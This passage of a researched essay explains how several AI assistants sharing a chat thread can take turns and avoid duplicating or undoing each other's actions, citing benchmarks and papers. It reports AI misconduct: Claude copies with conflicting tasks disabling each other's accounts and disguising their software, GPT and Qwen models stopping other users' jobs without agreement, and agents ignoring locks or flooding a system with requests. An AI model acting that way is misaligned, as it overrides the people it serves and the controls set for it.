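*Loop Engineering* (2026) accepts that discussion is useful when negotiation is itself the task. For information such as whether a step is complete or a person has approved it, the paper recommends a shared record that people can inspect and that survives a restart. On this view, the deployment assistant can record once that version 4.2 is live, and the others can look it up, instead of the assistant telling them and waiting for three acknowledgements. Discussion is still useful for deciding whether to restore the old version while the monitoring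 assistant is measuring, because one assistant's plan depends on the other's.

When assistants have something to negotiate, allowing a short exchange with a firm limit seems better than completely banning replies between them. A ban seems more suitable for threads in which they mainly answer people's questions. A possible compromise is to let one assistant trigger another only by mentioning it, though two assistants that keep mentioning each other can still get stuck in a loop.

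Even under a complete ban on replies, assistants can still trigger each other in a loop outside the thread. Suppose the support assistant updates a shared list of complaints, and any change to that list triggers the monitoring assistant, which adds the latest error rate. If that addition triggers the support assistant again, the two can keep editing the list all night without posting a message in the thread.

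## Which ways of assigning turns work, and at what cost?

A limit on replies can end a pointless exchange, but it doesn't determine which assistant should answer Chloe. Developers have several methods for that, from a simple rule about mentions to a protocol with a chairperson. Some leave useful information unposted or let duplicates through, while others are slow, need many model calls (requests to a language model) or stop working when one component fails.

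To compare the number of calls, suppose people post 100 messages in the incident thread and five of those messages need an answer from one assistant.

### Replying only when mentioned

In OpenClaw, the software that ran the assistants in *Agents of Chaos*, an assistant in a group replies only when someone mentions it, unless its owner changes the setting. OpenClaw's *Groups* describes what happens to a message from somebody who may trigger the assistant:

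1. If the message mentions the assistant, the software runs the model and normally posts its reply.
2. If it doesn't, the software stores the message without running the model.
3. When somebody next mentions the assistant, the stored messages become part of its context.

If assistants run only when mentioned, none responds to Chloe's question, because it mentions nobody. She has to mention the monitoring assistant, which requires knowing that it can query error rates. She then gets her answer as quickly as the model can write it. If people always mention the right assistant, the 100 messages need only five calls. Duplicates arise only when someone mentions several assistants. However, this method misses information that nobody thinks to ask for. The support assistant may have eleven complaints about uploads, but it won't report them until someone mentions it.

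OpenClaw can treat a message as a mention even if it doesn't tag the assistant. On several services, it does this with replies to the assistant's messages, and on Slack it also does this with any message in a thread the assistant has already joined. Owners can switch this off for Slack. If all three assistants ran on OpenClaw with these settings and Ana had mentioned each of them once, Chloe's open question would trigger all three. By default, OpenClaw can also recognise an assistant's name in plain text, so "Monitor was wrong earlier" could trigger an assistant called Monitor, even though the message isn't addressed to it.

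Owners can also drop the mention requirement, but OpenClaw then treats every message as a request that normally needs a reply. For assistants that should follow a whole conversation, OpenClaw recommends a quiet listening mode called ambient room events. In this mode, the model also runs on messages that don't mention the assistant and can update its memory, but its final text stays private. It can post only by calling a message-sending tool, so if it omits the call by mistake, the group misses a reply instead of getting an unwanted one.

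Quiet listening can catch requests that don't mention an assistant, but three listening assistants would run 300 times for the 100 messages, and all three could still decide to answer Chloe. An owner with several assistants in a room can therefore turn the mode on for only one. In Ana's thread, where the assistants come from different makers, the team would have to agree on which assistant listens and configure each product separately.

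### Taking turns in a fixed order

In a rotation, the assistants take turns in a fixed order, for example deployment, monitoring, then support. If each new question goes to the next assistant in line, Chloe's question reaches the one with the answer only a third of the time. Letting assistants pass works better. The deployment assistant reads the question first and either answers or passes, then the monitoring and support assistants do the same in turn. Each later assistant has the earlier answers in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

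The rotation makes people wait. If one assistant has the answer and is equally likely to be in any of the three places, the rotation needs two calls on average to reach it. At ten seconds per call, Chloe waits 20 seconds on average and 30 at worst. With ten assistants, the average would be 55 seconds. Most of the roughly 295 calls go to the 95 messages that need no answer, because all three assistants have to run and pass on each one. A crashed assistant also holds up everyone behind it, unless the software skips it after a time limit.

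A fixed order also gives the first speaker extra influence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* examined debates in which assistants answered separately, then saw each other's answers. Errors in reaching agreement became more common in the second round, after this exchange. Premature consensus, where the group agrees without checking the answer, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. In a rotation, only the first assistant answers without seeing another's answer. If the deployment assistant wrongly reports that the release is fine, the other two read this before writing anything.

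Rotation makes more sense when each turn depends on the one before it. If Ana decides to restore the old version, the deployment assistant has to report that this version is live before the monitoring assistant can measure its effect. The support assistant can then tell customers. The task determines the order, and no assistant has to run only to skip its turn.

### Waiting a random time

Even without an agreed order, assistants can avoid answering at the same time. Each one drafts its answer, waits a random time, checks the thread and posts only if nobody has answered yet. The method fails when one assistant checks the thread after another has sent its answer but before that answer appears.

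Suppose the deployment and monitoring assistants each wait a random time of up to 10 seconds before posting, and a post takes 2 seconds to appear. They collide if their waiting times differ by less than 2 seconds. For a maximum wait T and a posting delay d, the chance of a collision is 1 − (1 − d/T)², which here is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

With n assistants, the chance that only one posts is (1 − d/T)^n. For three, it is 0.8³, or 51%, so Chloe gets several answers about half the time. This is slightly better than the 44% chance of exactly one reply when three identical assistants decide separately, and Chloe always gets a reply if at least one assistant is willing to answer. But reducing collisions to 5% would require a maximum wait of almost two minutes, and the first answer would take about half a minute on average.

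It also matters when the assistant writes its answer. If it waits, checks the thread and only then spends eight seconds writing, the other assistant can't see the result until ten seconds after the check. The delay d then equals the maximum wait, and the two always collide. Writing the answer before checking avoids this but wastes every draft that the assistant doesn't post. All three assistants also have to read every message, which again comes to 300 calls.

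Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, used a related rule in an experiment with live text chats. Some of the three-member groups had one person and two AI teammates, and the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that any teammates might be AI. Each assistant checked the chat about every 25 seconds, an interval that varied randomly by up to a quarter, and wrote a message half the time. If two assistants tried to respond at once, the software chose one at random to go first and delayed the other by 10 seconds. An assistant could send at most three messages in a row.

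These rules were meant to make the timing look human. The researchers did not test the 10-second delay against any alternative, so the experiment doesn't show how well it prevents confusion. The rule also requires software that can detect both attempts to post, which assistants from different makers wouldn't have. A delay only spaces messages out unless the delayed assistant rereads the thread before posting.

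### Private bids

In bidding, each assistant reads the message and privately returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strong its reasons to speak are, much like the scores in Inner Thoughts. A simple program compares the numbers and gives the turn to the highest bidder, or to nobody if every bid is below some minimum.

Suppose the deployment assistant bids 0.8, the monitoring assistant 0.7 and the support assistant 0.4. The deployment assistant wins the turn. To stop one assistant from dominating, the program might subtract 0.2 from the bid of whoever spoke last. If that was the deployment assistant, its bid falls to 0.6 and the monitoring assistant wins.

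If the bids stay the same, the penalty then moves to the monitoring assistant, whose bid falls to 0.5, and the deployment assistant wins again with 0.8. The two alternate from then on, and the support assistant never speaks. Raising the penalty wouldn't change this, because it applies only to whichever assistant spoke last, and the other leader still bids at least 0.7. But if the program added a bonus of 0.1 for every turn an assistant had missed since it last spoke, the support assistant would win the sixth turn. It's less clear whether it should, since a low bid may mean that it has little to add.

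The main advantage of bidding is that it can use information that isn't in the thread. If twenty complaints arrive at once, the support assistant can raise its bid without posting them first. But assistants from different makers may use the scale differently, so 0.8 from one could mean the same as 0.5 from another. A maker could also train its assistant to bid high to make it more visible.

Even honest bids may be poor, because models judge themselves poorly. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, assistants stated their confidence on a scale up to 100. In the last round, their confidence averaged 93 when the group was right and 89 when it was wrong. It also rose about twice as much during debates that ended with a wrong answer as during those that ended with a right one.

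*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) found similar overconfidence in models deciding when to interrupt another speaker. The listening model received each message in short pieces and could interrupt after any of them. The tasks were a guessing game, meeting scheduling and a debate, all without people. Models that relied on a prompt interrupted too early. In meeting scheduling, 87.6% of their interruptions came right after the first piece, although a typical message had almost four. This made them miss information, and conversations grew from 11.5 to 15.0 messages.

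The researchers then trained a model, HANDRAISER, on simulations of how a conversation would continue after each possible interruption. They labelled an interruption as good if it reduced the total text without making the result worse. HANDRAISER reduced generated text by an average of 32.2% across the three tasks, with similar or better results. So models can learn to judge the value of a turn better than they do from a prompt alone, which is encouraging for bidding.

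The saving is less impressive than it looks. Just asking the speakers to be concise cut the text by about 27% on the same average. When the researchers let all three assistants in the scheduling task interrupt one another, the average round shrank from 103 tokens to 64, but the average number of rounds rose from 13.39 to 20.29. Multiplying these averages suggests a total saving of only about 6%. The assistants in Ana's thread could interrupt only if the chat service showed them unfinished messages, so asking for short answers would be the easier improvement.

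Bidding needs 300 calls for the bids and five for the replies. It also takes as long as the slowest bid, unless the program sets a deadline and ignores late bids.

### A moderator that picks the speaker

A moderator only chooses who speaks, whereas a team lead also directs the others' work. For each message, it goes through these steps:

1. It reads the message, the recent conversation and a short description of each assistant.
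2. It names one assistant, several assistants or nobody.
3. The software runs only the assistants it named.

The description "can query error rates and server logs" should be enough for the moderator to choose the monitoring assistant for Chloe's question. The 100 messages need 105 calls, and a small, cheap model like GroupGPT's separate judge can handle the moderator's share. The moderator adds the delay of one short call. However, it works from a description of the support assistant, not its data, so it may not account for the eleven complaints that assistant has just received.

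*M2HRI* used a central coordinator, itself a language model, to decide which robots spoke. It scored how suitable each robot was to respond, based on what the robot perceived, the conversation so far and the robot's personality. The robots that scored above a threshold then spoke one after another. Without the coordinator, each robot decided for itself whether to speak, based on what it perceived.

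Fifteen people rated the two versions after watching recordings of a person discussing AI in education with two robots. Coordination improved all three ratings. The rating for avoiding overlap improved most, by an estimated 2.09 to 3.65 points on a five-point scale.

The viewers did not take part in the conversation, and each version was a single recording. The statistics therefore show that viewers agreed about these two conversations, but they are weak evidence of how the coordinator would do in others. The person in the recordings also addressed individual robots directly, so having each robot answer only when named might have worked just as well. Overlap is less of a problem in text than in speech.

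*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, from October 2026, applies the label "moderator or hierarchy failure" to 42.9% of 3,211 failed debates. On comparable datasets, the label applied to 42.5% of failures and only 12.0% of successes, which at first looks like evidence against moderators. The category covers moderators, supervisors and methods of combining answers that chose badly, left a conflict unresolved or made an error worse.

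But the largest part of this category is "unstable coordination", in which the group keeps changing direction. It appeared in 26.7% of the failed debates. Weak oversight, such as a supervisor asking the wrong follow-up questions, appeared in about 11%, and a bad choice of final answer in about 7%. The comparison with successful debates is also uneven, because only the instructions for labelling failures were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong.

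More importantly, these moderators had a different job. In the ordinary debates, all the assistants spoke in every round, and the moderator only picked a final answer if they couldn't agree. In other runs, a supervisor also asked questions and gave guidance. In otherwise identical setups tested on the same questions, adding this hierarchy reduced switching between answers but not the overall failure rate. No people took part. The study gives good reason not to expect a moderator to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't show whether one would choose the right assistant to answer Chloe.

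### Formal floor control

Engineers who designed internet conferencing had to solve a similar problem for people. *Requirements for Floor Control Protocols* (Koskelainen, Ott and colleagues, 2006) sets out what a system for managing turns needs. The document, also known as RFC 4376, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It defines a floor as temporary permission to use something shared, such as the right to talk or control of a pointer on a shared screen.

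A central server records who holds the floor, and one or more chairs may decide who gets it. A request works as follows:

1. A participant asks the server for the floor and may add a topic.
2. The server either passes the request to a chair or applies an automatic rule, such as first come, first served.
3. The participant learns whether the request succeeded, and the server can tell the others who now holds the floor.
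4. The holder releases the floor when finished, or the chair revokes it.

The organisers can also set how many participants may speak at once. Ana's team could let one assistant answer ordinary questions and three answer when she wants separate opinions, though the software would have to hold back their answers until all three had finished.

Telling everyone who has the floor works only if they cooperate, so a conferencing system can also block audio or video from participants who don't have it. Koskelainen and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the server to keep someone from being heard, which is especially serious in a group that treats silence as consent. They require a way for the server and participants to check each other's identities. *The Binary Floor Control Protocol (BFCP)* (Camarillo, Drage and colleagues, 2021) specifies the current standards-track protocol for floor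 control.

The Open Floor Protocol applies the idea to conversations between people and assistants from different makers. It comes from the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, a project of the Linux Foundation's AI and data organisation. *AI Multi-Agent Interoperability* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two components. The floor manager, a program, passes messages between participants and keeps track of the conversation. The convener, an assistant with special powers much like those of a meeting's chair, makes the decisions that need judgement.

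In Ana's thread, Chloe's question would reach all three assistants. The deployment and monitoring assistants might each request the floor and give a reason. The floor manager would send both requests to the convener, which could grant the floor to the monitoring assistant for, say, 60 seconds. If the monitoring assistant ran over, the convener could revoke the floor and give it to the deployment assistant.

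The 2024 design also lets the convener mute an assistant. A muted assistant still receives messages and can still ask for the floor or send private messages, but the floor manager no longer delivers its public ones. The convener still sees them and can unmute the assistant. For worse behaviour, the convener can eject an assistant. Gosmar and colleagues give the example of one that tries to interrupt a conversation to offer time-share properties. The other participants never learn that this happened. That is welcome when the message is an advertisement, but Ana would probably want to know if the convener had removed her monitoring assistant.

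When LF AI & Data released version 1.0 of the Open Floor Protocol, it listed more sophisticated coordination between assistants as future work. Version 1.1.0 followed in January 2026. Dahl (2026) reports in *Open Voice Interoperability Initiative Releases Open Floor Protocol 1.1.0* that several assistants can now join a conversation at the same time, contribute independently and react to one another, while keeping private information to themselves. They can also describe their abilities in a standard form. The announcement shows one person with four assistants: an expert on world time, a source of space images, a checker for false statements and a content moderator.

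Under the Open Floor Project's *Open Floor Inter-Agent Message Specification Version 1.1.0*, floor rights are only advisory. Participants have the floor by default until they give it up or the convener revokes it. The floor manager records these changes but still delivers messages from assistants that don't have the floor. The convener can enforce its decisions by removing an assistant from the conversation. Removing the deployment assistant for answering out of turn would prevent further duplicates, but it would also leave Ana unable to restore the old version from the thread.

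The Open Floor Project describes support for conversations with many participants as "still somewhat experimental" and expects most of them to need a convener. The specification also leaves security and identity checks to separate documents. Until a team has settled those, another program might impersonate the convener and decide who speaks.

There seems to be no published trial of the protocol with users. Gosmar and colleagues illustrate their design with an invented scenario in which a man orders flowers through several assistants. The scenario shows how assistants from different makers could take turns in one conversation, but not whether people would find this quicker or clearer than mentioning the assistant they want.

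### One chooser or many?

There also seems to be no experiment comparing all of these methods in the same thread. The entries in this table follow from how each method works. The last figures assume that an assistant can consider a message in one call, and that bidding and floor requests need another call for the reply.

| Method | Missed contributions | Duplicates | Delay | Depends on | Calls for 100 messages |
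|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention only | Likely if people don't know whom to ask | Rare | Short after a mention | People choosing well | 5 |
| Quiet listening by all three | Rare | Common | Short | No single component | 300 |
| Fixed order with passing | Rare | Rare | Grows with each assistant | The program that keeps the order | 295 |
| Random delay | Rare | Common if waits are short | Long if collisions are to be rare | No single component | 300 |
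| Private bids | Possible if bids are poor | Rare | The slowest bid or a deadline | The program that compares bids | 305 |
| Moderator | Possible if it chooses badly | Rare | One extra call | The moderator | 105 |
| Floor control with a convener | Possible if it chooses badly | Rare if assistants comply | A request and a decision | The floor manager and convener | 310 |

The best argument for a central moderator is that assistants no longer have to guess what the others will do. Even a program that picked one of three willing assistants at random would give Chloe exactly one reply every time, though the best-placed assistant would answer only a third of the time. Any single moderator can prevent several assistants from answering at once, but choosing the right one takes judgement. This may be why avoiding overlap was the largest gain in *M2HRI*.

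A moderator also keeps computation low, because the assistants don't have to read every message. It gives people one place to set rules, including limits on how long assistants may keep replying to each other.

Independent assistants are harder to silence by mistake than moderated ones. If the moderator goes offline, no assistant answers unless the team has a fallback, such as having assistants reply when mentioned. A moderator that works but chooses badly may be worse, since nobody notices a missing answer, such as the support assistant's answer about the eleven complaints.

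When a thread includes assistants from several companies, someone also has to run the moderator. The chat service is the obvious candidate because it already receives every message, but it may sell its own assistant and have a reason to send questions to it. The conferencing requirements partly address this by letting a participant request the floor without revealing its identity to the chair, so a moderator could judge the request by its topic alone. This wouldn't help much if only one assistant could plausibly have made the request.

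There is therefore a stronger case for having a single moderator choose who posts than for letting it decide what people get to read. A team could have the moderator first decide whether a message needs an assistant. If it does, all three assistants would run, the moderator would let one of them post, and the other two could show a raised hand with a few words about what they have, similar to the one Jarvis used in Zoom meetings. This would take 115 calls for the 100 messages, only ten more than an ordinary moderator. Chloe would get one answer from the monitoring assistant, and Ana could see that the support assistant had eleven complaints waiting and ask for them.

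## How do assistants in one thread undo or duplicate each other's actions?

A moderator can ensure that Chloe gets a single answer, but it only decides who posts. Assistants also act through their tools, and these actions don't appear in the thread until an assistant reports them. Suppose Ana's team has allowed the monitoring assistant to roll back the software (restore the previous version) in case the deployment assistant is offline. At 3:10 p.m. Ana writes, "Uploads are still failing. Please roll back if nobody has started yet."

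### Two rollbacks from one request

Both assistants read the message and do what it asks:

1. At 3:10:05, the deployment assistant queries the release system and finds no rollback in progress.
2. At 3:10:09, the monitoring assistant does the same and also finds none.
3. At 3:10:25, the deployment assistant sends the command "go back one version", and the service moves from version 4.2 to 4.1.
4. At 3:10:29, the monitoring assistant sends the same command, and the service moves from 4.1 to 4.0.

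Both assistants report success, but customers now have software that is two releases old. It may lack a security fix or fail to open files saved in version 4.1.

Assistants can undo or duplicate each other's actions through a check-then-act race, in which the result of a check stops being true before the assistant acts on it. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the equivalent for shared data as two assistants reading the same version and both saving changes based on it, with neither rereading after the first save. A log is enough to detect this race because nobody has to judge whether the result makes sense.

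Assistants can take turns posting and still duplicate or undo each other's actions. If a moderator lets only the deployment assistant post, the monitoring assistant can still send its command. If both can post, a message such as "Starting the rollback" helps only if it appears before the other assistant last checks the thread before acting.

Assistants are unusually prone to such races because they are slow to act after checking. Suppose two assistants check at random moments within the same minute and each acts 20 seconds after its check. The chance that both act is 1 − (1 − 20/60)², or 56%. For two ordinary programs that act 0.05 seconds after checking, it is about 0.2%. The risk is higher in a shared thread because one message triggers both assistants at almost the same time.

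This race occurred between sessions of Bob, an autonomous AI assistant that works on software projects. Several sessions can run at once, and each checked for an existing request before asking an automated service to review a proposed code change. Bob (2026) explains in the blog post *How I Debugged My Own Spam* that two sessions checked the same proposal within seconds, found no request, and both posted one. The website was also slow to show new comments, so a session could miss a request that was already there. In an earlier incident, Bob had posted more than 45 unwanted requests, mostly because the software assumed that nobody had asked whenever the check failed.

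### Correct actions, wrong result

Assistants can also spoil each other's work while doing different tasks. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two assistants, with no people, on a live system of many software components. One had to find and repair every component running a faulty version. The other had to prepare a canary release, here a copy of one component that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

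The repair assistant listed the components and found three to fix. Before it fixed them, the other assistant copied one that still had the faulty version. The repair assistant then fixed the three on its list but not the copy, which was made after the list. Both assistants reported success, and the fault would have stayed hidden until customers reached the copy.

The error came from what one assistant read while the other was still working. If either had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the right version. Dividing the components between them would not have helped, because they never changed the same one. The support assistant could make the same kind of error in Ana's thread if it looked up the current version just before the rollback and then told customers that they have 4.2.

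### Four remedies for the double rollback

#### A claim that expires

A claim is a recorded, exclusive and usually time-limited right to carry out a task. It would work like this:

1. Both assistants ask a claim service for the right to roll back, for two minutes.
2. The service grants the claim to whichever request it processes first and refuses the other.
3. The holder checks again whether a rollback has begun, and starts one if not.
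4. The holder releases the claim when it has finished. If it crashes, the claim expires and another assistant can take over.

Without the second check, the deployment assistant could roll back, then release the claim, and the monitoring assistant could then get the claim and roll back again because of what it saw at 3:10:09.

Two assistants can still act on the same task if a claim expires too early. Suppose a claim lasts two minutes, but the deployment assistant's model takes three to respond. The monitoring assistant gets the expired claim and rolls back, and a minute later the deployment assistant sends its command too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats a claim as a way to allocate work, not as a guarantee that only one assistant will write. It gives each claim a number that goes up whenever the work passes to another assistant. If the deployment assistant held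 claim 7 and the monitoring assistant now holds claim 8, the release system rejects any command that carries a 7. The release system has to make this check itself, and it has to learn about claim 8 as soon as the service grants it. Otherwise, a late command from the deployment assistant could arrive before the release system knows to reject it.

*LAP* (2026), a protocol for assistants that operate laboratory instruments, also numbers its claims this way. An emergency stop goes through regardless of who holds the claim.

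Task claims work badly if assistants don't respect them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had its assistants claim tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the assistants held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty assistants got through about as much work as two or three, and Cursor found that more prompting didn't help. An expiry time would free a forgotten lock but wouldn't stop assistants from changing the file without it.

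An assistant whose request is refused may also keep repeating it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes assistants that managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested jobs 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

#### A version check before writing

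The release system can instead keep a state number that it raises with every change. Both assistants read that the service is at version 4.2 and that the state number is 57. Each then sends the command "go back one version, if the state number is still 57". The deployment assistant's command arrives first, so the system rolls the service back and raises the number to 58. It then refuses the monitoring assistant's command because the number is no longer 57. Neither assistant has to hold a lock, so if one crashes, it doesn't block the other.

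The error rate could take several minutes to fall after a rollback, so the assistant whose command was refused may reread the state, find number 58 and a high error rate, and send a new command with the right number. The version check would let this second rollback through, because it only tests whether the assistant's information is current.

The check also covers only what the software has recorded the assistant reading. Creating the canary copy would have passed a check on the copy itself, since nobody else had touched it. Recording everything an assistant reads is hard. *S-Bus* uses network traffic to reconstruct what was read, but Lyu and colleagues report that 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks did not appear in that traffic.

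A message in a shared thread can also carry outdated information past the check. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that an assistant that only reads can still influence what others do. In its tests with GPT-4o, such an assistant's decision reached others unchecked in 3% of the relevant sessions. If the monitoring assistant posts "the rollback hasn't helped" based on a reading taken five minutes earlier, and the deployment assistant rolls back another version in response, the release system checks only the state number, not the message. The paper recommends locking the data before reading it when wasted model calls are worse than a missed contribution.

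#### A request identifier

Two assistants can avoid rolling a service back twice by attaching the same identifier, such as "incident-31-rollback", to the command. The release system carries out the first command with that identifier and returns the same result for any later one, so the service goes back only one version even if both assistants send the command.

This works only if both assistants use the same identifier. Programs often generate a random one to safely resend their own requests, but two assistants doing this would produce two identifiers and two rollbacks. The identifier therefore has to be derived from the task, by a rule that every maker's assistant follows. A shared identifier can also block an action somebody wants. If version 4.1 turns out to be broken as well, a deliberate second rollback with the same identifier does nothing.

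Rewording the command helps too. "Set the version to 4.1" has the same result however many times the system carries it out, while each repeat of "go back one version" goes back another version. But a late repeat can still do harm. If Ana's team has since released a repaired version, 4.3, a delayed "set the version to 4.1" removes the repair.

Identifiers don't prevent conflicting actions. A rollback to 4.1 and a release of 4.3 are different requests, so the system will carry out both in the order they arrive.

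#### One assistant that may write

Ana's team could also withdraw the monitoring assistant's permission to change the release, so that only the deployment assistant can. The monitoring assistant would then ask in the thread for a rollback.

The best evidence for fixed responsibilities comes from teams of AI programmers with no people in them. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 20 subtasks to teams of up to five copies of a model. When the assistants chose their own tasks, they edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that a teammate had finished, and started work before the parts it depended on existed. These conflicts did not occur when the researchers assigned the tasks beforehand. The median number of failed tests was 4 with assigned tasks and 19 without. Teams with assigned tasks worked 1.36 times as fast as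 a single assistant, while teams that chose their own worked 0.88 times as fast.

The drawback of fixed assignments is that everyone waits for a slow teammate. The slowest assistant typically held up a round by 2.64 seconds with assigned tasks and by 1.42 seconds without them. In an incident, the wait could be much longer, since nobody else can roll back if the deployment assistant is offline.

A single writer's own sessions can also race with each other, as Bob's did. Bob later found a separate script that posted review requests without going through the shared check, so a team has to know every way an assistant can act. The writer may still act on outdated information from someone else.

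### What the remedies cost in practice

Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten pairs of office and system-repair tasks, chosen so that the two assistants would collide. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that could have resulted from doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

Locks, which here reserved everything an assistant read or changed, made far more runs correct, but the pair finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after the other. Version checks were slower than working one after the other, because a conflict made an assistant discard its work and start again. These restarts happened 0.95 times per run on average and raised token use to 1.83 times the normal amount.

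The researchers' own method, CoAgent, ranks the assistants at the start and lets them all act at once. When a higher-ranked assistant changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked one, which decides whether the change matters. In the canary example, the notified assistant corrected the version of its copy in 6.4 seconds and kept the rest of its work. Across all ten pairs, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the assistants work one after the other. In about 5% of runs, the notified assistant misjudged whether the change affected it.

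The ranking stops assistants from endlessly adjusting their work to each other's latest changes, a problem similar to a reply loop. The method also requires an undo action, prepared in advance, for every change. Emails and payments can't be undone, so they wait until all higher-ranked assistants have finished. For Ana's team, the harder requirement would be sending every tool call through one piece of software, since each assistant runs on its own maker's systems.

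### When each assistant waits for the other

Claims can also stop all progress. Suppose a careful rollback needs claims on both the release system and the measurements, so that nobody disturbs the before-and-after comparison. If the deployment assistant claims the release system and the monitoring assistant claims the measurements, each waits for the other to release its claim, and they deadlock. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, because both assistants read widely at the start and then needed to change something the other had locked.

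*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) measured deadlock among assistants, with no people taking part, using a classic computer science puzzle called the dining philosophers. Five assistants sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left first, none of them can eat.

When the assistants acted at the same time without messages, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing actions at random led to deadlock in only 13% of runs. The researchers then varied the arrangements for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

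| Arrangement | Runs that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0.0% |
| No messages, but a rule for which fork each assistant takes first | 0.0% |
| No messages, ten assistants instead of five | 10.0% |

One round of messages hardly helped the assistants coordinate. If they all announce "I'll take the left fork" at the same moment, they learn about the conflict but have no chance to change their plans. The same problem arises when two assistants post "Starting the rollback" together. With three rounds, the assistants choosing forks could adjust, but they then did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

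Making the assistants act one at a time prevented deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs, mostly because its copies kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock. Deadlock appears to be less common in larger groups than in a ring of five, based on the last row of the table.

These failures probably happen more because the assistants lack an agreed rule than because they can't think of one. In *TraceFix* (2026), a model asked to design a procedure for seven philosophers produced a correct order for taking the forks on its first attempt. Ana's assistants could agree to always claim the release system before the measurements. The deployment assistant would then get both claims and finish, while the monitoring assistant waited without holding anything the other needed. Letting claims expire would also break the deadlock,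 but it may return if both claims expire together and both assistants retry in the same way.

### Undoing each other on purpose

In the examples so far, the assistants had compatible goals. Anthropic also gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other, and no person intervened during the four-hour run.

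The assistants soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own software as a rival's. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy locked the others out and then let them back in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

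None of the four remedies would resolve such a conflict. An exclusive claim would make the assistants take turns, but each one could still undo what the last one did. If Ana wants 4.1 and Ben wants 4.2, somebody has to decide whose instruction counts before an assistant can know which change to keep.

### When each person has their own assistant

Most groups fall somewhere between a shared task and a direct conflict. People want different things from something they share, but a sensible compromise exists. *Worse Together* tests this case by comparing a coordinator with teams in which each user has their own assistant. Its 77 scenarios fall into four environments:

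- **Shared budget:** 4 to 16 researchers each have jobs to run overnight, and the computing budget can't cover them all.
- **Release cutoff:** four programmers each want a repair included in a release, but there isn't enough testing capacity to include all four.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so an assistant has to move somebody's routine appointment and find that person another one.
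- **Group order:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a particular request that affects the others.

Paliskara and Namchittai are releasing all of these except the release cutoff as MAMUBench, a benchmark of 74 scenarios. The table gives results for two Claude models, with teams that could send messages:

| Environment | What the score measures | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
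|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release cutoff | Value of included repairs, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Group order | Runs that honoured the particular request | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

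Teams whose assistants could not message each other did far worse with the shared budget, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. They also rarely honoured the request in the group orders.

#### Shared budget: too little action, or too much

A smaller share of assistants acted in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the assistants in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also started later and used more of their budget on jobs that never finished. A statistical analysis linked low participation, late starts and unfinished jobs to lower scores. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in other teams of assistants, since no assistant had the job of deciding which work mattered most.

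The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping a minor job frees money for an important one, and the score doesn't include what the minor job's owner thinks about it. A team that chose its assistants by group results alone might therefore pick the ones most likely to cancel other users' jobs. A Claude model judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not compare its judgments with people's.

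#### Clinic: safe bookings that nobody made

The clinic's software already had two safeguards like those discussed above. An assistant could hold an appointment slot for 15 minutes, and the calendar blocked double bookings. These safeguards prevent two assistants from taking the same slot, but the teams mainly failed by leaving urgent patients without an appointment.

When Opus 5 missed a patient's deadline, it had often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. It did this for 75% of the patients whose deadlines it missed in scenarios where each patient explained everything in one call. In other scenarios, the facts came in over several calls, some from relatives who reached a different assistant. In 80% of the misses in those scenarios, at least one assistant still had all the facts by the end of the run.

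Messages between assistants didn't always help. In the runs that both kinds of team completed, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and communicating ones 69.5%. Qwen3.8-max also did better in silence, and only GPT-5.6-terra did better with messages. One likely reason is that everyone could read the same calendar and patient notes, so assistants could share information without writing to each other. The shared budget had no such notes, and silent teams did much worse there. An up-to-date record of the incident might help Ana's team more than another channel for the assistants.

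#### Group orders: messages that arrived too late

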